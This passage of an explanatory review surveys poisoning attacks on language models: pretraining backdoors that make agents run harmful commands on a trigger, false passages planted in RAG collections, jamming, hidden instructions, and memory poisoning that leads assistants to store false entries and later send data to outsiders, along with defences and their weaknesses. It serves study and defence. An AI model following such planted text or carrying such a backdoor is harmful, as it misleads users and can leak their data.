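| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents attempted the harmful command at most 0.06% of the time, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as agents without a backdoor. A company testing such an agent on its normal work would therefore not notice the backdoor.

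But 0.1% was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. These documents were shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so the total amount of poison was similar, at about 500,000 tokens. That result comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison succeeded on only 0.8% of prompts. Still, it suggests that an amount of poison that reliably makes a model write nonsense is far too little to make a fully trained agent reliably run a harmful command.

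The study doesn't test whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Nearly every commercial model is trained further after pretraining, so a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives that training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their nonsense backdoor does. Their language-switching backdoor weakened slowly when they continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text. It weakened much faster when they fine-tuned a model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which brought the success rate close to zero.

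That fine-tuning targeted the planted behaviour directly, although it never included the trigger. Safety training may do something similar for obvious kinds of harm, because it teaches a model to refuse them. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't rely on the training data to cover it.

Hu and colleagues found that clean training had almost no effect on the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. They cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues found the opposite in their fine-tuning experiment. The two studies used different behaviours and kinds of clean training, so both results may well be right.

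Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor that needed no trigger. In a model with 65 million parameters, the poison raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after clean fine-tuning. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The larger model kept less of the planted preference, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments larger models kept more of the backdoor. Perhaps a response to a specific trigger is harder to remove than a general opinion, but neither study tested this.

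Later training can even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which clean reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, had this effect on a dormant backdoor. This did not happen when the researchers had used less poison.

### Can an outsider get text into the training data?

All these researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves. A real attacker has to get it in from outside, and Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, rather than the number of documents needed.

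*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large image collections whose publishers distribute lists of web addresses and leave users to download the pictures themselves. A site's content or owner may change after the publisher compiles the list, so a user may download something different from what the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought them control over 0.01% of either of two popular collections. In the smaller one, which has about 400 million pictures, that is about 40,000.

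Text collections have a related weakness. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. A malicious edit that is online when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot, even if a moderator removes the edit from the site minutes later.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted by outsiders on other people's web pages, for instance as comments, would reach a language model's training data. They multiplied three shares. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the usual quality filters:

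0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The researchers conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the data, which would be a large but possible spam campaign. The estimate relies on simulations with one public set of filters, because the researchers did not want to post anything on real sites. It may be too high, since some sites block automated comments in ways they could not see.

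In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a large training dataset. People have since begun to make tools for poisoning training data, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tests filters on text that such tools produce.

### Checking where the data comes from

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the trained model. Defenders of image classifiers, by contrast, had to publish a defence before the attackers designed their attacks.

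As a simple check, the publisher of a collection can include a cryptographic hash with every address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. Users can then discard any file that has changed since the publisher saw it. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten collections adopted such checks. But a harmless change, such as resizing a picture, also changes the hash, and a hash can't help if the file was already poisoned when the publisher first saw it.

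For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues recommend collecting articles in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo malicious edits. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, but they did not test how well this works.

### Filtering

If an attacker gets N poisoned documents into the raw data and a filter catches a share q of them, N × (1 − q) remain. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100, so a filter that caught 60%, leaving 100, would probably have been enough. If the attacker had planted 10,000, the filter would have had to catch 99%. False alarms matter less, because a developer with hundreds of billions of tokens can spare some clean text.

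Ordinary quality filters remove a lot of poison, but mostly without detecting it. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the filters rejected most of these pages whether or not they contained poison. Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting, in which a language model rephrases the training text. This removed nonsense and other unnatural poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

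Filters for poisoned data have had mixed results. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports success against a range of attacks on datasets of captioned images, in tests with 19 attack configurations. The filter looks for patterns that many examples share. Its developers warn that it also removes some clean data and that adaptive attacks remain a problem.

The evidence is less encouraging for text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filter settings caught none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary, relevant training data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning can survive filtering and rewriting. Some of the defences it tested used full knowledge of the attack, which is much more than a developer would normally have.

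### Looking for triggers in the finished model

A developer can also examine the trained model for signs of a backdoor. One method tries to get the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this method detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A method that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time.

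All 41 models had backdoors with a fixed output. The method was less reliable on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, where the output varies. It found a working trigger in most of these, but not all. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, and a trigger made of ordinary text, like the one Hu and colleagues used, might not look suspicious.

Other methods find something related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was a word about deployment. The method produced a group of phrases about deployment. None of them activated the backdoor, but they would still help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

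It may be easier to notice the moment when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals. In controlled tests, they separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly without being given the trigger. But such a classifier works only if it checks for the right signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless planted trigger that makes it switch from English to French. A classifier that identifies languages from the internal signals still reported English through most of the model's later stages of processing, even though the model was about to write French.

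An agent with a backdoor must eventually attempt the harmful action, whatever the trigger is. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking commands before they run and asking the user to confirm risky ones. Developers can do both without finding the poisoned documents or the trigger.

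## PoisonedRAG: false passages in a knowledge base

An attacker can make a help assistant give wrong answers about refunds without changing the model or its training data. Adding a false passage to the documents it searches may be enough. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works. For each question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", they chose a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook, and added a few false passages to a RAG system's document collection to see whether the system would give that answer.

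PoisonedRAG assumes an attacker who can add passages to the knowledge base but can't read the rest of it or send questions to the language model. In the black-box version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever, the part of the system that computes embeddings and picks passages. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a retriever that anyone can download.

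### Two conditions for a planted passage

A planted passage must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires its embedding to be close enough to that of the target question for the retriever to pick it. The generation condition requires the passage to lead the model to the attacker's answer once the model reads it. If an employee asks about the refund deadline, a false note about parking fails the retrieval condition, while a passage that discusses refunds at length but never gives a deadline fails the generation condition.

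Zou and colleagues compared their attack with simpler ones designed for only one of the two conditions. Passages that the retriever nearly always picked but that contained no false answer succeeded for at most 6% of questions. On one collection, passages that gave a false answer but were not designed to be retrieved made up about half of the retrieved passages and succeeded for 69% of questions. Passages designed for both conditions made up 96% and succeeded for 97%.

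PoisonedRAG evaluated the attack on three collections often used to test question answering, with 100 target questions per collection and five planted passages per question. The retriever gave the model the five passages closest to each question. The attack success rate, reported here for the black-box version, is the share of target questions that got the attacker's answer.

| Collection | Passages | Correct answers without attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success (PaLM 2) | Attack success across eight models |
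|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% |

The eight models included GPT-4, which resisted the attack no better than the small open ones. The choice of retriever also made little difference, with success rates between 83% and 100% across the three tested. A program counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, so it could in principle count a response that rejected that answer. When the researchers checked the black-box results on Natural Questions by hand, their rates differed from the program's by at most five percentage points.

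Access to the retriever's parameters hardly helped the attacker. Black-box success rates were above 90%, which left little room for improvement, but in one case the white-box attack did much worse than the black-box one, at 74% against 91%. Athalye and colleagues listed such a result as a warning sign, and here it suggests that the white-box attack was not the strongest possible.

The system retrieved the planted passages for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers. A company that tests its assistant on ordinary questions would therefore probably miss the attack, just as an accuracy test does not reveal a backdoor.

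### Why the share of the collection hardly matters

The model receives only the k passages closest to the question, so planted passages can make up a far larger share of what it receives than of the collection. The five planted passages were about 0.0002% of a collection of 2.7 million. With k set to five, they took 4.8 of the five places on average, or 96%.

Suppose a planted passage has a similarity of s to the question. The retriever picks it whenever

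(number of other passages with similarity above s) < k

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the collection. If a company adds a million documents about payroll, the ranking for a question about refunds stays the same, because none of the new documents is similar enough to the question. Honest passages can push out a planted one only if they cover the same topic and score higher. Zou and colleagues also tested a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times the size of the smallest one, and the same number of planted passages succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions.

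In retrieval, the number of poisoned passages matters more than their share because of how the software ranks passages. The number also mattered more in the 250-document experiment, but researchers can only partly explain why.

Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones but does not reliably stop the attack. With k at 50 and five planted passages, at least 90% of the retrieved passages are legitimate, yet the attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions. The attacker could also respond by planting more passages, and longer inputs take more computation to process.

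The number of planted passages affects whether PoisonedRAG works, but they don't have to be a majority of all the passages retrieved. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes an attack with a single passage, argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. Many honest passages are on the right subject but don't contain the answer, so they give the model no competing answer to a false one. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) planted one false passage among ten, and two small models gave the attacker's answer to between 37% and 80% of questions.

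### Wrong answers, refusals and hidden instructions

An attacker may prefer that the assistant give no answer at all. A restaurant owner might want an AI summary to leave out bad reviews, or an employee might want to hide complaints from a manager. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this kind of attack jamming. Their attacker can plant one document and edit it. The attacker can also send the system questions and read its answers, but doesn't know which models the system uses.

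They tested six open models on 100 questions from each of two collections, and counted a question as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not after. Their main method jammed 28% to 73% of questions, depending on the model and the setting. The retriever picked the planted document for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for another question.

A refusal is harder to recognize as an attack than a wrong answer, because it makes no claim to check and chatbots often refuse for legitimate reasons. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with better scores on standard safety tests tended to be easier to jam. Those tests partly reward reluctance to answer, which this attacker exploits.

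The attack transferred poorly between models. A document made for one of the six open models jammed at most 19% of questions on another. Adversarial images and jailbreak suffixes often transfer, and one likely reason for the difference is that someone who jailbreaks a chatbot writes most of its input, while here the attacker writes only one passage in five.

A planted passage can also contain a hidden instruction, such as one to forward the user's question to a stranger. Researchers disagree about whether passages that contain only false information also count as prompt injection. Shafran and colleagues class all RAG poisoning as indirect prompt injection, while Zou and colleagues treat false knowledge as something different. If prompt injection means that a model follows planted text as an instruction, only passages with hidden instructions qualify, because a false claim that refunds take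 90 days contains no instruction.

The defences StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in its data, but a false claim about refunds contains no instruction. Retrieval is also meant to provide passages that the model can base its answers on. Hidden instructions were the weaker attack in tests by Zou and colleagues, producing the wrong answer for 62% to 93% of questions, compared with 91% to 99% for false passages.

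### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary RAG system puts all the retrieved passages into one input, so a single false passage can influence how the model reads the rest. Xiang and colleagues propose a defence, RobustRAG, that retrieves ten passages as usual but gives the model the question with only one passage at a time. It then combines the ten answers in a way that limits the influence of any one answer.

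The simplest way to combine the answers from separate passages is a vote, which works for multiple-choice questions. Suppose eight passages lead to the right answer and two to a wrong one. If an attacker replaces one of the eight, the right answer still wins by at least 7 to 3. Replacing three can produce a tie, and replacing four can give the attacker a majority. This holds whatever the false passages contain, because a passage can't change the answers drawn from the others.

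Voting doesn't work for free-text answers, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the rest, without the passages. One false passage can raise a keyword's count by at most one, so with a threshold of two, a keyword supported only by that passage is dropped. A second version, which suits longer texts, instead combines the model's probabilities for the next token.

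Xiang and colleagues determine which answers are certain to survive an attack by going through every set of keywords that an attacker could leave the model with and checking that the final answer is right each time. The guarantee resembles the one from randomised smoothing for image classifiers, since both defences rely on a lead too large for a limited attacker to overturn. The limit here is on the number of false passages rather than the size of the change to an image.

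With one planted passage among ten, they could guarantee a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers. Results against actual attacks were better than the guarantees. On one set of questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate against a small Mistral model fell from 80% to between 11% and 15%. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same in most tests, but the system took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

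The guarantee does not hold when the attacker controls half of the retrieved passages. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment, nearly all of the retrieved passages were planted, so a vote among them would confirm the false answer. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and point out that a person relying only on those passages would also be misled.

Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that depend on more than one of them. Suppose an employee asks whether the refund deadline was longer in the year the current director joined. One document gives the year and another lists the deadlines, so a model that reads them separately may answer "I don't know" both times. RobustRAG can put passages into groups, but then there are fewer votes and one false passage can corrupt a whole group. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer.

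Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions often need two articles. The attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the system answered only 5% of questions correctly. That 5% is close to the worst case, because they used a very strict setting as well as a simplified version. *PRA-RAG* (2026), another defence of this kind, combines results from many small samples of the retrieved passages. Its default test has one poisoned passage among eight.

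### Rerankers and filters

Many commercial RAG systems place a reranker between the retriever and the model. The reranker reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates, which is slower than comparing embeddings but more accurate. Companies install rerankers to improve answers. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that they also stop many poisoning attacks, even though they were trained only on unpoisoned text.

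They asked Llama3-8B 500 questions from Natural Questions. The table gives the share of questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer, with no reranker and with each of two small rerankers. The single-passage attack is a version of the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
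| Single false passage | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Hidden instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |

The rerankers removed hidden instructions almost completely but let through many false claims. A reranker scores how well a passage answers the question, and a fluent false answer scores about as well as a true one. Yang and colleagues also converted all candidate passages to a common form before reranking, so a reranker without this step might do worse. They then designed a stronger attack for systems with rerankers, and report that it works well even with a single planted document. Rerankers therefore help against existing attacks, but an attacker who expects one can regain some of the lost success.

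Other defences try to recognise poisoned passages and delete them. TRIS, proposed by Bin Munir and colleagues, groups the retrieved passages with a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. It also looks for structural signs of tampering, and can use a language model to check whether a passage contradicts what that model learned in training. The grouping and structural checks together cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA. An older filter, TrustRAG, did about as well on both.

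When the attacker knew how TRIS was built, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32%. The language-model check reduced it to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each question. The check can also work against the purpose of RAG, because companies use retrieval partly to supply facts that the model doesn't know or has wrong. TRIS makes an exception for passages that look like genuine updates, but it still discarded some legitimate ones.

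False alarms are a wider problem. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across several retrieved passages. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 clean questions for which several honest passages gave the same answer. The detector can flag such agreement as a coordinated attack, even though agreement between sources is normally a reason to trust an answer.

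Even a 13% false alarm rate may be too high. If attackers targeted one question in a thousand, the detector would raise about 130 false alarms for each attack.

### How researchers test these defences

Researchers report near-perfect detection for many filters. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences to see whether the test data had made detection too easy. In eight, the poisoned passages shared a telltale feature because of how researchers had built them, and in five more, a difference in length or repetition could identify them. For six, the published material was not enough to tell whether the data had such a flaw. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-alarm rate for the setting that the defence would use in practice.

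To measure the effect, Kumar and Sahaym removed the telltale feature from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still picked 93% of them. A filter called RAGuard, which had missed 19% of the poisoned passages, now missed 76%. RAGuard's inventors had tested it on attacks like the original PoisonedRAG, but a real attacker has no reason to leave the feature in.

A second problem is how filters are evaluated. A filter gives every passage a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold, but researchers often report only how well the scores rank poisoned passages above clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym built a filter, then altered the test passages without changing their false claims. In a randomly chosen pair of one poisoned and one clean passage, the filter still gave the poisoned one the higher score about 95% of the time. But nearly all the scores had dropped below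 the threshold, and the filter missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. With a new threshold that wrongly blocked 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32%. A company can set such a threshold from the scores of clean passages alone, so it can partly fix this failure if it accepts more false alarms.

The study is small, with 40 test questions for each collection, and Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt most of the filters themselves. The damage also varied a good deal. When they ran TrustRAG's original code on passages without the telltale feature, it still removed 98% of them in one setting and 85% in another. The results therefore don't show that filters in general are useless, but readers can learn little from a published detection rate unless they know how the researchers made the poisoned passages.

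*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135 works published up to April 2026 and found similar weaknesses across the field. Few of the defences, RobustRAG among them, had been tested against attackers who knew about the defence. The published success rates can't be ranked because researchers gave their attackers different access and different numbers of passages. RobustBench largely solved this problem for image classifiers, but RAG defences have no comparable shared test.

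In 42 of the survey's 64 works on attacks, the attacker starts by tampering with the collection, but only four of its 56 works on defences intervene at that stage. Most of the other defences try to filter passages or limit the damage after retrieval, or protect private documents from leaking. The exact numbers depend on the selection, since experts chose most of the 135 works from 552 that qualified, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of ten to one.

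### Who can write to the collection?

All these experiments assume that the attacker can get passages into the collection. How realistic that is depends on who owns it.

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of its articles, and their attack needs only a handful of edits. But they added their passages to a copy and did not test whether real edits would survive. A real edit would have to be online when the system copies the page, as with the snapshots used for training data. A system that refreshes its copy often will pick up more bad edits but also drop them sooner.

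Posting is easy and expected on review sites and forums, but a site may notice a burst of similar reviews from new accounts. Shafran and colleagues limited their attacker to one document partly for this reason. The same risk makes an attack with five passages per question harder than one with a single passage.

To target an assistant that searches the web, an attacker has to get a page into the top results. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top ten, so they concentrate on the case of one bad page among ten. That assumption is weaker for obscure questions, where the attacker may have few honest pages to compete with. One bad page can be enough to mislead an ordinary system, even if the page wasn't written as an attack. Xiang and colleagues cite Google's AI Overview, which suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable text on a web page.

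Even a company's own collection can contain text from outsiders who have no account, because many companies let their assistants search customer feedback and support tickets, which outsiders write. Employees can add documents too, and they know what their colleagues are likely to ask. An outsider has to guess the question, though not its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the target questions, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

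Voting works poorly for a company's document collection. Ten web pages may give the height of Mount Everest, but a company probably has only one document on its refund policy. An attacker who plants one false version ties the vote, and an attacker who plants two wins it.

On the other hand, a company can know who wrote each document, which a web search engine often can't. Xu and colleagues found four defences at the level of the collection. Two record where documents come from, and the other two trace a wrong answer back to the passages responsible, so that someone can delete them. The company could have its help assistant answer refund questions only from documents that the finance department has approved, and keep customers' messages in a separate collection. The assistant would then never retrieve a false ticket instead of the real policy, but this rule would not stop an employee who can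 approve documents.

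## Memory poisoning: false entries that last across conversations

A company can decide which documents its help assistant searches, but the assistant writes its own memory, partly from outsiders' emails and web pages. An attacker has to reach the assistant only once to plant a false entry in this memory. By the time the entry takes effect, the user may have forgotten the email or page it came from.

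### How an assistant writes and reads its memory

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the application has to store notes and add some of them to the model's input later. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on memory, describe session t with two equations:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

The first equation describes reading from memory. M_{t−1} is the memory left by earlier sessions, and x_t is the user's new request. The function ρ selects the entries c_t, often by their similarity to the request, and the application adds them to the model's input. The second equation describes writing to memory. τ_t is the record of the whole session, including the request, the agent's actions, the results from its tools and its final answer. When the session ends, the function U combines this record with the old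 memory to produce the new memory, M_t.

The attacker in MemoryDojo changes a single tool result by adding hostile text p after the genuine result o, so the agent receives o ∥ p. Suppose a customer's email falsely claims that refund confirmations must also go to an outside address, and the help assistant opens this email in session 1. The email is a tool result, so it becomes part of τ_1, and U may write the claim into M_1. In session 6, the employee asks the assistant to confirm a refund. The claim resembles the request, so ρ includes it in c_6, and the assistant may also send the confirmation to the outside address. The attacker has done nothing since session 1, and the email is no longer in the model's input.

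*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four occasions on which agents write to memory. An agent may save something because a piece of text tells it to, or because its system prompt tells it to keep whatever seems important. It may also summarize a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. In the last three cases, the model judges what is worth keeping, so a false claim can get in because it looks useful.

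Saving an outsider's words to memory can also give them higher priority. HERMES, one of two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. A claim from a stranger's email first arrives as a tool result, which has the lowest priority. If the agent saves the claim to memory, it can enter later sessions in the system prompt, which the model is supposed to trust most.

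### What the attacker has to control

The first studies assumed a powerful attacker. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can add entries directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base and has full access to the model that computes its embeddings. The false entries come up only when a request contains a chosen trigger, as in a backdoor attack. *AgentPoison* tested agents for driving, question answering and health records, with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. The agents retrieved false entries in 82% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 63%. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval figure better. But the trigger has to appear in the user's request, which an outsider does not normally write.

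*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that requires much less access. The attacker only sends the agent queries and reads its answers, as an ordinary user would. In tests on three agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the agents stored the false records in 98.2% of cases on average, and the attack changed how they handled another user's query in 76.8%. A medical agent might, for example, look up the wrong patient's prescription.

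MINJA works only if all users share one memory, which Dong and colleagues argue is common in agent software. An assistant that keeps separate notes for each employee would be exposed only if the attacker took over an employee's account.

By 2026, researchers were testing attacks by people who have no account and control only outside content, as in the web page attacks of 2023. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked five memory systems, each running on four models, through emails and calendar invitations. The agents stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. Anyone who can email the user can attempt this, but they can't see the memory and have to guess what the user will ask.

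### Hidden in Memory: stored, recalled and acted on

The most detailed study of this threat model, *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026), tested six models against an attacker who controls only material the user gives the assistant to read, such as a document, web page or code repository. The attacker wants the assistant to store a false memory about the user, for instance that the user prefers a certain brand or wants exported files sent to a certain address.

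Each of the study's 700 test cases combined a document with a false memory. The memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or character in 500 cases, and actions an agent should take in the other 200. The study also compared two designs. In one, the model calls a memory tool itself. In the other, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to keep. The table shows how often the false memory was stored.

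| Model | Preferences, memory tool | Preferences, memory manager | Agent actions, memory tool | Agent actions, memory manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

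The figures in the paper's abstract, 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi, come from the first column, where the attack worked best. The rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

A stored entry does no harm until it is recalled in a later session and the model acts on it. To measure recall and action, Pulipaka and colleagues started new conversations without the original document. They tested every model with the same number of false entries, even though some models would rarely have stored one. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory, and half were not.

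When a separate model selected which memories to read, it picked the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once the false memory was in the input, agents took or attempted the harmful action in 60% to 89% of related tasks, depending on the model. The false memory also influenced 42% to 85% of answers in ordinary conversations on related subjects.

These percentages have different denominators, so the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish is their product. For Kimi K2.6, with related requests and agent actions, this is

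0.830 × 0.976 × 0.815 ≈ 0.66

The next table gives the same calculation for the five models in this part of the study. Each row is based on 100 cases.

| Model | Stored | Recalled, if stored | Acted on, if recalled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60% |
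| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only three of the 100 false memories, so its two rates of 100% mean little. For unrelated requests, the full attack succeeded no more than 5% of the time on any model. GPT-5.5 stored every false preference in this part of the study, but these affected its answers to only 58% of related requests and to none of the unrelated ones.

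False memories about sending data to outsiders were among the harder to get stored. But once they were in the input, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind of harmful instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues think false memories work best when they look like useful background about the user, because developers train assistants to use such information. An agent can complete the user's task and send a copy of the file to a stranger in the same session, and the user would see the expected result.

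Because the researchers had to reconstruct parts of the commercial assistants, sometimes from leaked prompts, they also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the main experiment, so these aren't general success rates, but the results show that the weakness exists in real products.

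### Following one false entry over many sessions

*Hidden in Memory* examines one later conversation at a time. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed agents through whole sequences of tasks, using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with five memory systems. In the main test, they ran 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions involving office work, travel, banking or workplace chat. The hostile text appeared once, in the first session.

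| Memory system | Runs that stored it | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the harmful action | Runs with at least one later harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

These results are for hostile text that the researchers tuned to each memory system. With untuned text, between 15% and 46% of runs led to a later harmful action.

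Graphiti stored the hostile text in every run but retrieved it much less often than the other systems did. It keeps a full record of each session, but its search returns short facts drawn from that record, which may omit the hostile text. A storage rate near 100% is therefore a poor predictor of how often a system will cause harm.

Most tests of prompt injection stop after one session, so they would miss much of the effect of memory poisoning. When the agent used the A-MEM memory system, it carried out the harmful action in the first session in 19% of runs and in at least one later session in 71% of runs.

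False entries can also multiply, because an agent that acts on one may record what it did and so create another poisoned entry. Among later sessions that retrieved poisoned entries, between 37% and 63% retrieved at least one that the system had written or altered after the original one.

In a further test, the researchers first loaded each system's memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. Every system then retrieved the poison less often than in the same task sequences without this history. With Letta, the share of later tasks that retrieved it fell from 56% to 8%, and no later task led to the harmful action. With Memora, 45% of runs still led to the harmful action. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to someone who has used an assistant for months.

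### Companies that ask to be remembered

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites, which opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source.

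Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies were all real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons have made the practice easy to copy.

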